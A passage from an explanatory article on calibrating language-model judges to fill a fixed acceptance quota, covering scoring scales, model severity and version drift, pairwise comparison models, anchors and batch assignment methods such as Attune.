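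When ties remain, a stated tie-break gets the count right. Suppose 4% of resumes score 10 and another 18% score 9. To accept 10% of resumes, the employer needs all of the 10s and a third of the 9s, so the software can accept each 9 with a probability of one third. Xue and colleagues instead ordered tied frames by their identifiers. A fixed rule like this gives the same result every time, but it favors people who applied early if the employer numbers resumes as they arrive. Neither kind of tie-break measures which of the tied applicants is better.

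### How the numerical scale changes the scores

The choice of scale affects the scores themselves as well as the number of ties. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on thirteen numerical scales while the rest of the evaluation stayed the same. On the 0–5 scale, 78.9% of the scores were 5. After all scores were converted to a common 0–100 range, 14.2% of those from the other twelve scales differed from the 0–5 score for the same answer by more than 10 points. This share was higher on tasks that call for judgment, such as rating writing, than on tasks with checkable answers.

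Some of the shifts came from a preference for familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, so answers that would have received full marks on the 0–5 scale got the equivalent of 80 out of 100. Telling the model to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer made the scores more stable. On a set of math problems, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. But 95.4% of the answers then received the maximum, so an employer would be unable to pick out the top 10% from such scores.

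Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three common scales, allowing fractions on each. Agreement between the average score of six models and that of twelve human raters was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also measured how well each model agreed with itself when only the scale changed. This agreement was above 0.9 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but it averaged 0.74 for rating chatbot answers, with Mistral-7B at 0.48.

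These agreement figures depend on both how a scale orders the cases and where it places their scores. With a measured cutoff, a new scale changes who passes only if it changes the order. An employer should therefore choose the scale before drawing the reference sample and look for one that separates the cases near the cutoff. Average agreement with human scores doesn't show whether a scale separates those cases.

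### Severity and version changes in essay scoring

Even on a shared scale, models differ in severity, as they did with conference papers. In a preregistered study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but Llama 3.3-70B scored the essays 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a difference of 219 points.

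That difference matters if a school has a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, essays that humans passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the whole set. To correct for severity, Sunkavalli compared each model's scores with human scores on a few essays and shifted all of the model's scores by the average difference. The typical error, averaged over the models, fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Thirty to 100 essays were therefore enough to get most of the improvement that such a shift can provide.

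The remaining error comes largely from disagreement about individual essays, which a uniform shift can't fix. After the correction with 100 essays, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% of the essays and wrongly passed 16%. Averaging repeated calls made each model's scores steadier but didn't bring them closer to the human scores.

A school that wanted the top tenth of the essays, regardless of how good they were, could skip this correction. Each model's cutoff would come from its own scores, so Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3-70B would both select a tenth of the essays despite the 219-point difference. Calibrating to a quota takes a random sample of cases but no human labels, which become necessary when the cutoff has to meet an accuracy target. The software in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026), for example, measures error rates on a small labeled sample and projects them onto the unlabeled pool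 before it picks a cutoff.

Meeting the quota doesn't ensure that the right essays pass. If the scores are normally distributed and the model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, only about a third of the essays in the model's top tenth are also in the humans' top tenth, compared with a tenth if essays were chosen at random. Human scores contain errors too, so the match with true quality could be better or worse. Human labels are useful for checking the model's ranking, even though you can set the cutoff without them.

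A new model version can make a measured cutoff wrong overnight. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in all five:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3-70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

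The drop of 133 points is about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. If the model's scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff that accepted 10% of essays under Sonnet 4.5 would accept about 2% under Sonnet 4.6. Keeping the cutoff after the move to Nova 2 Lite would raise the acceptance rate from 10% to about 28%.

A school can't always stay on the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when its provider classed it as a legacy model. But a small test can catch most changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, though detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. If the scores have shifted, the school can score its stored reference sample with the new version and use those scores to set a new cutoff.

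### LinkedIn's single-item scoring

A measured cutoff only makes sense if a case would get the same score no matter which other cases the software processes with it. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a LinkedIn labeling system with this property. The system decides which qualifications a member's profile supports, such as "holds a registered nurse license". LinkedIn's earlier system put 20 qualifications in one prompt and had the model write a list of yes and no answers, so each answer could depend on the other qualifications and the answers before it.

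The new system asks about one qualification at a time and reads the answer from the model's probabilities without generating any text. If *z*(YES) and *z*(NO) are the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, the qualification's score is

*s* = exp *z*(YES) / (exp *z*(YES) + exp *z*(NO))

The software accepts the qualification if *s* is at or above a threshold, which LinkedIn can change without retraining the model. LinkedIn wants to know whether the profile supports the qualification and has no quota to fill, so it sets the threshold by comparing decisions with reference labels. An employer with a quota could use the same kind of score and set the threshold from the scores in a reference sample.

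Sending every qualification in a separate request would be slow, because the model would have to reread the profile each time. In LinkedIn's tests, the profile and instructions averaged 744 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and a qualification averaged 28. The engineers therefore put one profile and 200 qualifications into a single request, and blocked the model from using one qualification when it processes another. They also gave each qualification the position it would have had directly after the profile, so the model scores each one as if it were the only one in the request.

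When the engineers shuffled the qualifications, at most 0.01% of the new system's decisions changed, which they attribute to rounding differences in the computation. The older method changed 0.86% of its decisions even with the most training data. The new system also handled about 1.9 times as many decisions per second when members updated their profiles. (The two systems ran on different software, so the scoring method may not account for the whole gain.)

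A resume screener would save less this way. If the shared text is ρ times as long as each item, sharing it cuts the number of input tokens by a factor of at most 1 + ρ. LinkedIn's ρ is about 27. For an employer, the shared text is the job posting and each item is a whole resume. If the posting is half as long as a typical resume, the employer can save at most a third of the input tokens.

LinkedIn versions the prompt, the trained model, the answer tokens and the threshold together. A cutoff set from a reference sample needs the same versioning, because it applies only to scores produced in exactly the same way.

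### When the sample doesn't resemble the pool

The main objection to this approach is that a cutoff measured on 400 resumes is right only for a pool that resembles those 400. If the employer sets the cutoff from the first 400 applicants and later applicants are half a standard deviation stronger, about 22% of the later applicants will pass, the same share as if the model had misjudged the pool by that amount. Scoring 4,000 early applicants instead of 400 wouldn't help, because a larger sample reduces only the random error.

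Xue and colleagues saw this problem when they replaced the 80% quota for each operation with a single stored threshold. They could then decide on each frame immediately, but the share of frames accepted varied between operations. An employer that uses one cutoff for nurses and drivers might likewise accept 10% of all applicants but 18% of the nurses and 2% of the drivers. If the quota applies to each job, each job needs its own reference sample.

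Borrowing a cutoff from a similar task is also risky. When Sunkavalli compared the Brazilian essays with a set of American ones, five of the eleven models differed markedly in severity between the two sets. Even on the same Brazilian essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate marks made some models more severe and others more lenient, by up to about 0.8 standard deviations.

The employer will eventually find a mismatch through the audit, but only after sending out some of the decisions. If 88 of the first 400 new applicants pass instead of 40, the employer has promised 48 extra interviews and must withdraw them, find room for them or be stricter with later applicants. A random sample of the whole pool would prevent this, but the employer can't draw one while most of the pool has yet to apply. An employer hiring for a new kind of job has to either wait until enough people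 have applied or start with a provisional cutoff and adjust it as more resumes arrive.

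## Comparing cases in pairs

A cutoff works only if the model uses its scoring scale the same way for every resume. Under the third view, the software shows the model two resumes at a time and asks which is better, so no scale is needed. After many such comparisons, the software uses the model's choices to rank the resumes, then selects the top 10% to fill a 10% quota.

People who favor comparing cases in pairs think that comparing two things is easier than judging one alone. The idea comes from experiments on people, which began long before language models existed.

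### Judging one thing at a time

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people tried to identify stimuli from a known set, presented one at a time. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more. Miller expressed the limit in bits, where *n* bits are enough to distinguish 2ⁿ equally likely alternatives. The limit for pitch was about 2.5 bits, or six tones. People could identify about five levels of loudness, four levels of saltiness, and ten to fifteen positions of a pointer along a line. The average across everything he reviewed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

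Poor hearing doesn't explain the limit on how many tones listeners can identify. Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 had almost no effect on the limit. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another still couldn't identify all ten in a single series.

Miller applied his figure of 6.5 levels only to stimuli that vary in one respect, whereas resumes vary in many. People can identify 24 positions of a dot in a square, and they recognize hundreds of faces, which also differ in many ways. If a screener could sort resumes into only 6.5 levels of equal size, the top level would hold about 15% of the pool, too many for a 10% quota. Sun and colleagues found a small number of confidence levels in language models, but asking sub-questions produced many more, so the small number isn't evidence that models share the human limit.

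The psychologist Donald Laming argued in *Human Judgment* that "there is no such thing as absolute judgement". In his view, a person who seems to judge one thing alone is comparing it with something else, such as the previous item.

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, turned this idea into a model of the tone experiments. In the model, the listener has no lasting memory of how loud or high each tone is. The listener combines the perceived difference between the current tone and the previous one with the feedback on the previous answer. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the listener answers 6.

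Psychologists still dispute this model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that people became more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, and objected in 2007 that the model failed to predict this. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the effect when researchers fit it to individual trials, but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later reported two experiments as evidence against the model.

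Even a judge who works purely by comparison needs to know where the categories begin and end. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, point out that a judge of evenly spaced stimuli needs to know only how large a difference makes one category, while uneven spacing requires long-term knowledge of the whole structure. Likewise, a screener who knows that a resume is a little better than the last one can't tell whether it belongs in the top tenth without knowing where the top tenth starts.

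### Parducci's range and frequency

In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula for how the other items a person has seen affect a rating:

*J* = *w* · *R* + (1 − *w*) · *F*

*J* is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. *R* is the item's position between the lowest and highest items seen, and *F* is its percentile among those items. The weight *w* is usually close to one half.

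Suppose a teacher rates an essay whose quality is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, after reading one of two sets of essays. Both sets include the essay itself:

| Quality of the essays | *R* | *F* | *J*, with *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 100 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| 0, 30, 80, 90, 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

On a seven-point scale, the same essay would get about a 4 in the first set and a 3 in the second. A teacher with a *w* of 0 would report the essay's percentile among the essays read so far, which is what a quota requires if those essays resemble the pool. Real ratings also depend on the range, so they aren't percentiles, but they contain some information about rank.

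A fresh call to a language model contains no earlier cases, so the previous resume can't affect the score, and the model's standard can't drift as a human's can when the mix of cases changes. But the call also gives the model no information from which to work out *F*. In pairwise comparison, each call includes one other case from the pool, and software combines the results.

### Turning wins into scores

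The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a way to do this in 1927, the law of comparative judgment. He assumed that a judge's impression of a case varies from one look to the next. In Case V, the simplest version of the law, impressions vary normally around the true quality of each case, with the same standard deviation σ for all cases and independent errors. The judge picks the case that makes the better impression. If two cases have qualities *a* and *b*, the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of σ√2, so

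P(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / (σ√2))

A case that is better by σ wins about 76% of the time. The software can also use the formula to infer the difference in quality from the share of wins.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which makes the arithmetic easier:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

The difference between two scores is then the natural logarithm of the odds that one case beats the other. Suppose an employer has four resumes, A to D, and several judges compare three of the six possible pairs twelve times each:

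| Pair | Result | Odds | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 9 of 12 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| B and C | B wins 8 of 12 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| C and D | C wins 9 of 12 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |

If D's score is 0, then C has 1.10, B has 1.79 and A has 2.89. Nobody compared A with D, but the scores imply odds of 18 to 1 (3 × 2 × 3) that A would win, a probability of 95%. Thurstone's formula gives 96% from the same results, so the choice between the two models rarely matters much.

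In a real pool, the comparisons overlap and don't agree perfectly. The software then looks for the scores that make the observed results most likely, by maximizing

*L* = Π P(winner beats loser)

with one factor for each comparison.

Only differences between scores affect these probabilities. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, and software usually sets the average to 0. If this year's applicants are all better than last year's by the same amount, their scores will look the same as last year's. A quota still works, because the top tenth of the ranking is a tenth of the pool in any year. But an employer who wants to compare the two years has to include some of last year's resumes in this year's comparisons.

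If a language model is the only judge, it may give the same answer all twelve times a comparison is repeated. A resume that wins every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry score, because a higher score always fits the results better. Comparing each resume with several others and using the model's probabilities both help. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, describe a version in which a 70% preference for A counts as 0.7 of a win for A and 0.3 of a win for B. They first average the model's answers over both orders of the pair, because models tend to favor one position.

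One method combines several language models as judges. It divides the difference between two cases' scores, *a* − *b*, by a number specific to each judge, which is small for a judge that separates cases sharply and large for a noisy one. The method estimates these numbers together with the scores, without human labels. On sets of machine-written texts, it ranked the texts better than a plain average of the judges' probabilities did. Some preferences still form loops, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can reproduce a loop.

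### Comparative judgment of exam essays

Education researchers have used this method for decades and call it comparative judgment. Teachers or examiners see two pieces of work on a screen and choose the better one, without a detailed mark scheme. Software then turns their choices into scores. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, for example, Walland and Benton (2026) told examiners not to re-mark the essays and said a gut reaction was fine.

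The usual measure of reliability estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the essays:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If SD is 2 and MSE is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated this figure for 101 sets of comparisons, most of them from education, and found a median of 0.91. They also split the judges of each set into two random groups and correlated the two groups' scores. The median correlation was 0.79, lower partly because each group made only half of the comparisons.

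Even with a reliability of 0.9, which is high, chance determines many decisions near a cutoff. Suppose two independent rounds of judging each select the top tenth, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Only about 69% of the people selected in one round will also be selected in the other. With a correlation of 0.8, the overlap is about 56%.

More comparisons generally raise reliability. Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are essays. Each comparison uses two essays, so each essay appears in about twenty. But more comparisons can't make judges agree about matters of taste. Members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas in three sets, and all three sets had reliabilities below 0.8, although each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons.

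The time adds up quickly. Walland and Benton had fifteen examiners judge 100 pairs each from a set of 150 English essays. They removed the results of one examiner whose choices didn't fit the others', and then calculated what would have happened with fewer comparisons. To check the scores, they correlated them with the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam:

| Comparisons per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay | Hours for 1,000 essays |
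|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 122 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 304 |
| 18.67 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 568 |

Ordinary marking by one examiner took an estimated 149 hours for 1,000 essays, and its correlation with the other essay was 0.64. Comparison was therefore more accurate only when it took much longer. (In 157 hours, three examiners could each give every essay a quick separate mark, with a correlation of 0.71 on a different set of essays.)

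Language models work faster and cost less than examiners, but comparing cases in pairs multiplies their workload even more. Scoring 1,000 resumes separately takes 1,000 calls with one resume in each. Putting every resume in twenty comparisons takes 10,000 calls with two resumes in each, so the model reads 20,000 resumes. Showing each pair in both orders doubles both numbers.

### Adaptive pairing inflates reliability

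Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds almost no information to the estimates of their quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first essay wins. This product is 0.25 when the essays are evenly matched and 0.09 when the better one wins 90% of the time. Adaptive comparative judgment therefore uses the results so far to pair essays of similar estimated quality.

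Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a very high reliability of 0.97. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data with no real differences in quality.

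Suppose the judges toss a coin for every pair. Half of the essays win their first comparison by luck. The software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, so an essay that wins again has beaten an apparently strong opponent, and its estimated score rises further. After several rounds, a long chain of lucky wins separates the top from the bottom. Adaptive pairing rarely compares essays from the two ends directly. Random pairing would do so often, and the results would show that neither end was better. The standard deviation in the reliability formula therefore grows, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays.

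Real data fit this explanation. In the sets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item that Kinnear and colleagues analyzed, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), the same bias may affect the items' order, and current statistical corrections don't remove it. Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive in response to such concerns. Wheadon's company, No More Marking, which is the largest platform for comparative judgment, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own.

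An employer who runs a tournament between resumes, in which winners are compared with other winners, should therefore be suspicious of a high reliability figure, because the ranking may still be largely noise. The acceptance rate will be right even then, since the software can count off the top 10% of any ranking. A better check is to compare a random set of pairs twice, with different judges if possible, and see how well the two rankings agree.

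### Placing one new resume with anchors

A full ranking requires the whole pool, but employers often want to answer an applicant on the day the resume arrives. They can compare the new resume with anchors, which are resumes whose standing is already known. If the software draws the anchors at random from the pool, the share that the new resume beats seems to estimate its percentile. A resume that beats 18 of 20 anchors would seem to be at the 90th percentile, so the obvious rule for a 10% quota is to accept any resume that wins at least 90% of its comparisons.

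This rule is far too strict if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that quality in the pool follows a standard normal distribution and that each comparison adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference between the two cases. (In Thurstone's notation, σ√2 is 1.) A resume at the 90th percentile has a quality of 1.28. A random anchor has a quality with a variance of 1, and the noise adds another 1, so the resume wins with a probability of

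Φ(1.28 / √2) = Φ(0.91) ≈ 82%

Noise pulls every win rate toward 50%, because the judge will sometimes pick a weak anchor over a strong resume. To win 90% of its comparisons, a resume needs a quality of 1.28 × √2, or 1.81, and only 3.5% of the pool is that good. Out of 1,000 applicants, the employer would accept about 35 instead of 100.

The correct cutoff in this example is a win rate of 82%. But that number depends on how noisy the judge is. If the noise has standard deviation τ, a case of quality *x* wins with a probability of Φ(*x* / √(1 + τ²)), which gives:

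| Noise (τ) | Win rate at the 90th percentile | Share accepted by "wins 90%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 82% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.2% |

Using a single anchor from the 90th percentile produces the opposite error. With noise of 1, an employer who compares each resume with the anchor once would accept 18% of applicants, even though the anchor is exactly at the right level. There are many more resumes just below the 90th percentile than above it, so noise lifts more resumes over the anchor than it pushes under. If the employer takes the majority of nine comparisons with independent errors, the acceptance rate falls to about 12%. Asking the same model nine times may help less, because it can repeat the same mistake.

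Comparing resumes in pairs still requires a calibrated cutoff. The employer can take 400 random resumes, compare each one with the same set of anchors, and use the 40th highest win rate as the cutoff. This is the procedure for separate scores, with win rates in place of scores. It corrects for the judge's noise even if nobody knows how large the noise is. The employer needs to measure the cutoff again after changing the model, the prompt or the anchors.

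Calibration gets the acceptance rate right, but a few comparisons still place an individual resume only roughly. With 20 random anchors and noise of 1, a resume at the 90th percentile wins 16.4 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Results within one standard deviation of that average would place it anywhere from the 81st to the 97th percentile. With 100 anchors, that range narrows to between the 86th and 93rd percentiles. Since 20 comparisons allow only 21 possible win rates, many resumes will tie, as they do when a model scores on a coarse scale.

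### What anchors cost

Anchors have the advantage that every resume costs the same, however large the pool is. For 1,000 resumes, the main options compare as follows:

| Method | Calls for 1,000 resumes | Calls for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 1,000 | 1 |
| Sorting, if every answer is right | up to 8,977 | up to 10 |
| Random pairs, each resume in 20 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 20 anchors for each resume | 20,000 | 20 |
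| Every possible pair | 499,500 | 1,000 |

The sorting figure is for merge sort, a standard algorithm that combines short sorted lists into longer ones. To place a new resume in the finished list, the software compares it with the middle resume, then with the middle one in the remaining half, and so on. This takes few comparisons, but one wrong answer early on sends the resume to the wrong half of the list.

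Anchors take twice as many calls as random pairs because each comparison with an anchor gives information about only one new resume. Comparing the resumes with each other is therefore better when the whole pool has already arrived, but anchors are worth the extra calls when the employer can't wait for the rest.

### Which anchors work best

The best evidence on anchors comes from tests of AI systems rather than from selecting people or documents. Developers often rank chatbots by comparing each one's answers with those of a single chatbot, the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 chatbots as the anchor on 750 prompts. Five language models judged every possible pair of chatbots, making about 870,000 comparisons in all. The researchers checked how closely the ranking from each anchor matched the ranking from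 all pairs.

Mid-level chatbots made the best anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation with the full ranking was about 0.96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and about 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest of the 22 chatbots. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other chatbot, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked against each other. The weakest chatbots also made poor anchors.

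Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two chatbots if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. The share of informative prompts was 45% with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. A test needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one chatbot wins 55% of them. That takes about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. In trials with only ten prompts, the strongest and weakest chatbots consistently ranked among the three least informative anchors, so developers can spot bad anchors with a small test.

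In these tests, the judge can compare each of a chatbot's 750 answers with the anchor's answer to the same prompt. A resume is a single document, so the sample sizes don't carry over directly. Middling anchors work because an anchor that beats or loses to nearly every case can't separate the cases, and this applies to resumes too.

But a "middling" anchor should be close in quality to the cases the employer needs to tell apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that a test of strong systems needs a stronger anchor. For a 10% quota, the difficult cases are around the 90th percentile. With noise of 1, resumes at the 85th and 95th percentiles beat an anchor of median quality 85% and 95% of the time. Against an anchor at the 90th percentile, they win 40% and 64% of the time. The gap between their win rates grows from 10 to 24 percentage points. Although results near 50% vary more by chance, the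 employer needs only about half as many comparisons to tell the two resumes apart. An employer who wants a whole percentile scale should spread the anchors out, while one who needs a single cutoff should put most of them near it.

How the model uses the anchors also matters. GPT-5-mini still gave inflated ratings when Zhu and colleagues put one anchor paper for each rating into the prompt and had it rate papers on a scale. In a pairwise comparison, the model only picks the better of two papers, and software works out a paper's position from the answers.

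### Ranking conference papers by comparison

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) used pairwise comparison to apply a quota to conference papers. The test set was a tenth of a collection of 26,707 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. A language model first wrote a review of each paper from a detailed rubric. The software then drew random pairs, and a model read both papers with their reviews and chose the better one. It made up to 20,000 comparisons. At that maximum, each paper appeared in roughly 15, similar to the number in the education studies.

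The software turned the results into ratings with Glicko-2, a system designed to rate players by their wins and losses. The ratings matched the conferences' decisions fairly well. The conferences had rejected most papers with low ratings, and the share of accepted papers rose steadily above a rating of about 1,200. Papers chosen for the most prestigious presentations were mainly at the top of the ratings.

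The software accepted the 25% of papers with the highest ratings. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues preferred this to asking a model for a yes or a no because it let them set the acceptance rate precisely and avoided any bias the model has toward accepting or rejecting. The judge doesn't need to know what share of papers the conference accepts. Qwen2.5-7B had the 30% figure in its prompt and accepted nearly everything, but a model with the same leniency could not raise the acceptance rate here, because every comparison has one winner and one loser.

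The researchers repeated the process with four models, o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured how often each pair reached different decisions on the same paper. For comparison, two human committees at NeurIPS disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021. Pairs of models from the same company generally disagreed less often than the human committees, as did many pairs from different companies. But some pairs from different companies disagreed more often than a random baseline.

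If two judges each accept 25% of papers at random, they disagree on 37.5% of all papers, and each rejects three quarters of the papers the other accepts. All four models accepted the same share of papers, so their decisions differed only because they ranked the papers differently. For some papers, acceptance depended on which company's model made the comparisons.

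## Judging cases in batches

Under the fourth view, the software gives the model several cases at once and applies the quota to that batch. To accept the top 10% of 20 resumes, for example, it puts all 20 in one prompt and instructs the model to pick the best two. The model can follow this instruction because it has all the resumes in front of it, and the software can check that it named exactly two before using the answer. A pairwise system cannot apply the 10% quota in a single call, because each call contains only two cases.

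Batches may also improve judgments, since the model reads competing cases side by side. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper on finding the first wrong step in written solutions, cites earlier work in which models judged more reliably when they evaluated several items together. For that reason it scores solutions jointly, though the shared context caused a failure that the method had to correct. Batches also save money, because the software sends the job posting and instructions once per batch instead of once per resume.

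### Scores, rankings and joint assignment

The simplest way to use a batch is to ask the model to score every case in it. *BatchEval* (2024) rates texts this way and regroups them over several rounds, so that no text's score depends on only one set of neighbors. Its ratings agreed with human ratings better than scoring texts one at a time did, and cost less. The older model Llama-2-13b benefited only from batches of two or three.

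Joint scores don't meet a quota by themselves, because the employer still needs a cutoff, and an 8 in one batch may not mean the same as an 8 in another. The order of the cases can also change which ones pass. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five trained scorers that ranked passages almost equally well. After the same passages were reshuffled, the sets that scored above a threshold overlapped by 0.84 for the most stable scorer and 0.66 for the least stable, where 1 means identical sets.

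If the model instead ranks the batch or names the best two, it meets the quota within the batch exactly, unless its list omits or repeats a resume. But a rank doesn't measure how strong the batch was, so the second-best of 20 excellent resumes gets the same result as the second-best of 20 poor ones.

Software can also collect the judgments first and then assign all the outcomes together. *OTTER* (2024) does this with models that output a probability for each possible label. As *GeoTTER* (2026) describes the method, giving case *i* the label *j* carries a penalty of −log *p*ᵢ(*j*), and the software picks the assignment with the lowest total penalty among those that give every label its target share.

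When the choice is between accepting and rejecting, choosing the combination of judgments most likely to be all correct selects the same cases as sorting by probability and taking the top share. With several grades, the two methods can give different results. Suppose a teacher has one A and one B left for two essays. The first has a 60% chance of deserving an A and a 40% chance of deserving a B. The second, which is unconventional, has a 55% chance of deserving an A, a 5% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. Giving the first essay the A and the second the B has a 3% chance of being right about both (0.60 × 0.05). Swapping the grades has a 22% chance (0.40 × 0.55), so the second essay gets the A.

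### How Attune fits scores to a target

Attune, the scoring system that Chopra and colleagues built, is the most complete example of joint assignment. The model compares only two records at a time, but the software scores the whole pool as one batch.

The software first builds a graph of comparisons. It links all the records through a random set of pairs, then adds more random pairs until a pool of *n* records has *n*(*n* + 1)/4 comparisons. Chopra and colleagues' formula gives 62,625 comparisons for 500 essays, about half of the 124,750 distinct pairs, although they call the graph sparse and put it at 25% of all possible pairs. For each pair in the graph, GPT-4.1 picks a winner or declares a tie, and gives its reasons.

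An integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, then chooses a score *s* for every record. Each comparison has a variable *v*, which is 0 if the scores respect the verdict and 1 if they contradict it. If A beat B, the scores must satisfy

*s*(A) − *s*(B) ≥ 1 − *M* · *v*

where *M* is the number of points on the scale. When *v* is 0, A has to score at least one point more than B. When *v* is 1, any two scores are allowed. A tie works similarly, with equal scores in place of the one-point gap. The program has to be able to contradict some verdicts because the model's preferences can form loops.

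A user can also set a target size for each score group. The software then minimizes

Σ *w* · *v* + Σ (over + under)

Here *w* is 1 for a win and 2 for a tie. "Over" and "under" count how far each group is above or below its target size.

The target is therefore a preference that the comparisons can override. In a pool of 500 essays, each essay appears in about 250 comparisons. Moving one essay from a group with too many to a group with too few reduces the total by two points, so the program won't make the move if doing so contradicts three more wins. An employer with exactly 50 places would have to make the group sizes a strict requirement, which an integer program can also handle.

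### Attune and a prompt with the same target

Chopra and colleagues tested Attune on 86 simulated casualties, 500 student essays and 500 products that a search for "upholstered bed" might return. They compared it with an ordinary scoring prompt that a program called GEPA had improved by reviewing its mistakes and rewriting it. Both methods received the true distribution of the experts' scores as their target. For essays, the improved prompt included the target share of 4s, about 52%, and an instruction to calibrate scores accordingly.

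The results show the share of records that received exactly the expert's score:

| Method | Triage | Essays | Product relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no feedback | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Prompt, with target | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Attune, no feedback | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Attune, with target | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

With the target, Attune was 12 to 15 points more accurate than the prompt. The target can't explain the lead on triage, because Attune was already 24 points ahead without the target and lost two points, or about two patients, with it. On the essays, the target helped both methods greatly, mainly because the experts had given more than half of the essays the same score. A system that gave every essay a 4 would have reached about 0.52, better than the improved prompt.

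The evaluation also favors Attune because Attune made over 60,000 comparisons to score the 500 essays, while GEPA had a budget of 5,000 scored outputs for improving its prompt.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how closely the two methods matched the target distribution. The accuracy figures set only a loose limit on the mismatch. Attune scored 61% of the essays correctly, so at most 39% would have to change groups for the group sizes to match. For the prompt, the limit is 54%. The test therefore supports Attune's accuracy, but it doesn't show how far either method would miss an employer's quota.

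The scores also depend on which model makes the comparisons. When four models judged the same pairs, they agreed 66% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 declared ties in 23% of comparisons and Gemma 2 in 5%. The penalty for contradicting a tie is twice the penalty for contradicting a win, so a model that declares more ties pushes the program more strongly toward giving records the same score.

Some of the experts who tried Attune objected to setting a distribution at all. An emergency surgeon, a real estate attorney and a healthcare compliance specialist found it objectionable in sensitive fields such as triage, where the cases themselves should determine how many are urgent. Two teaching assistants thought it suited grading on a curve or screening resumes for a fixed number of places.

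### Taking two from every twenty

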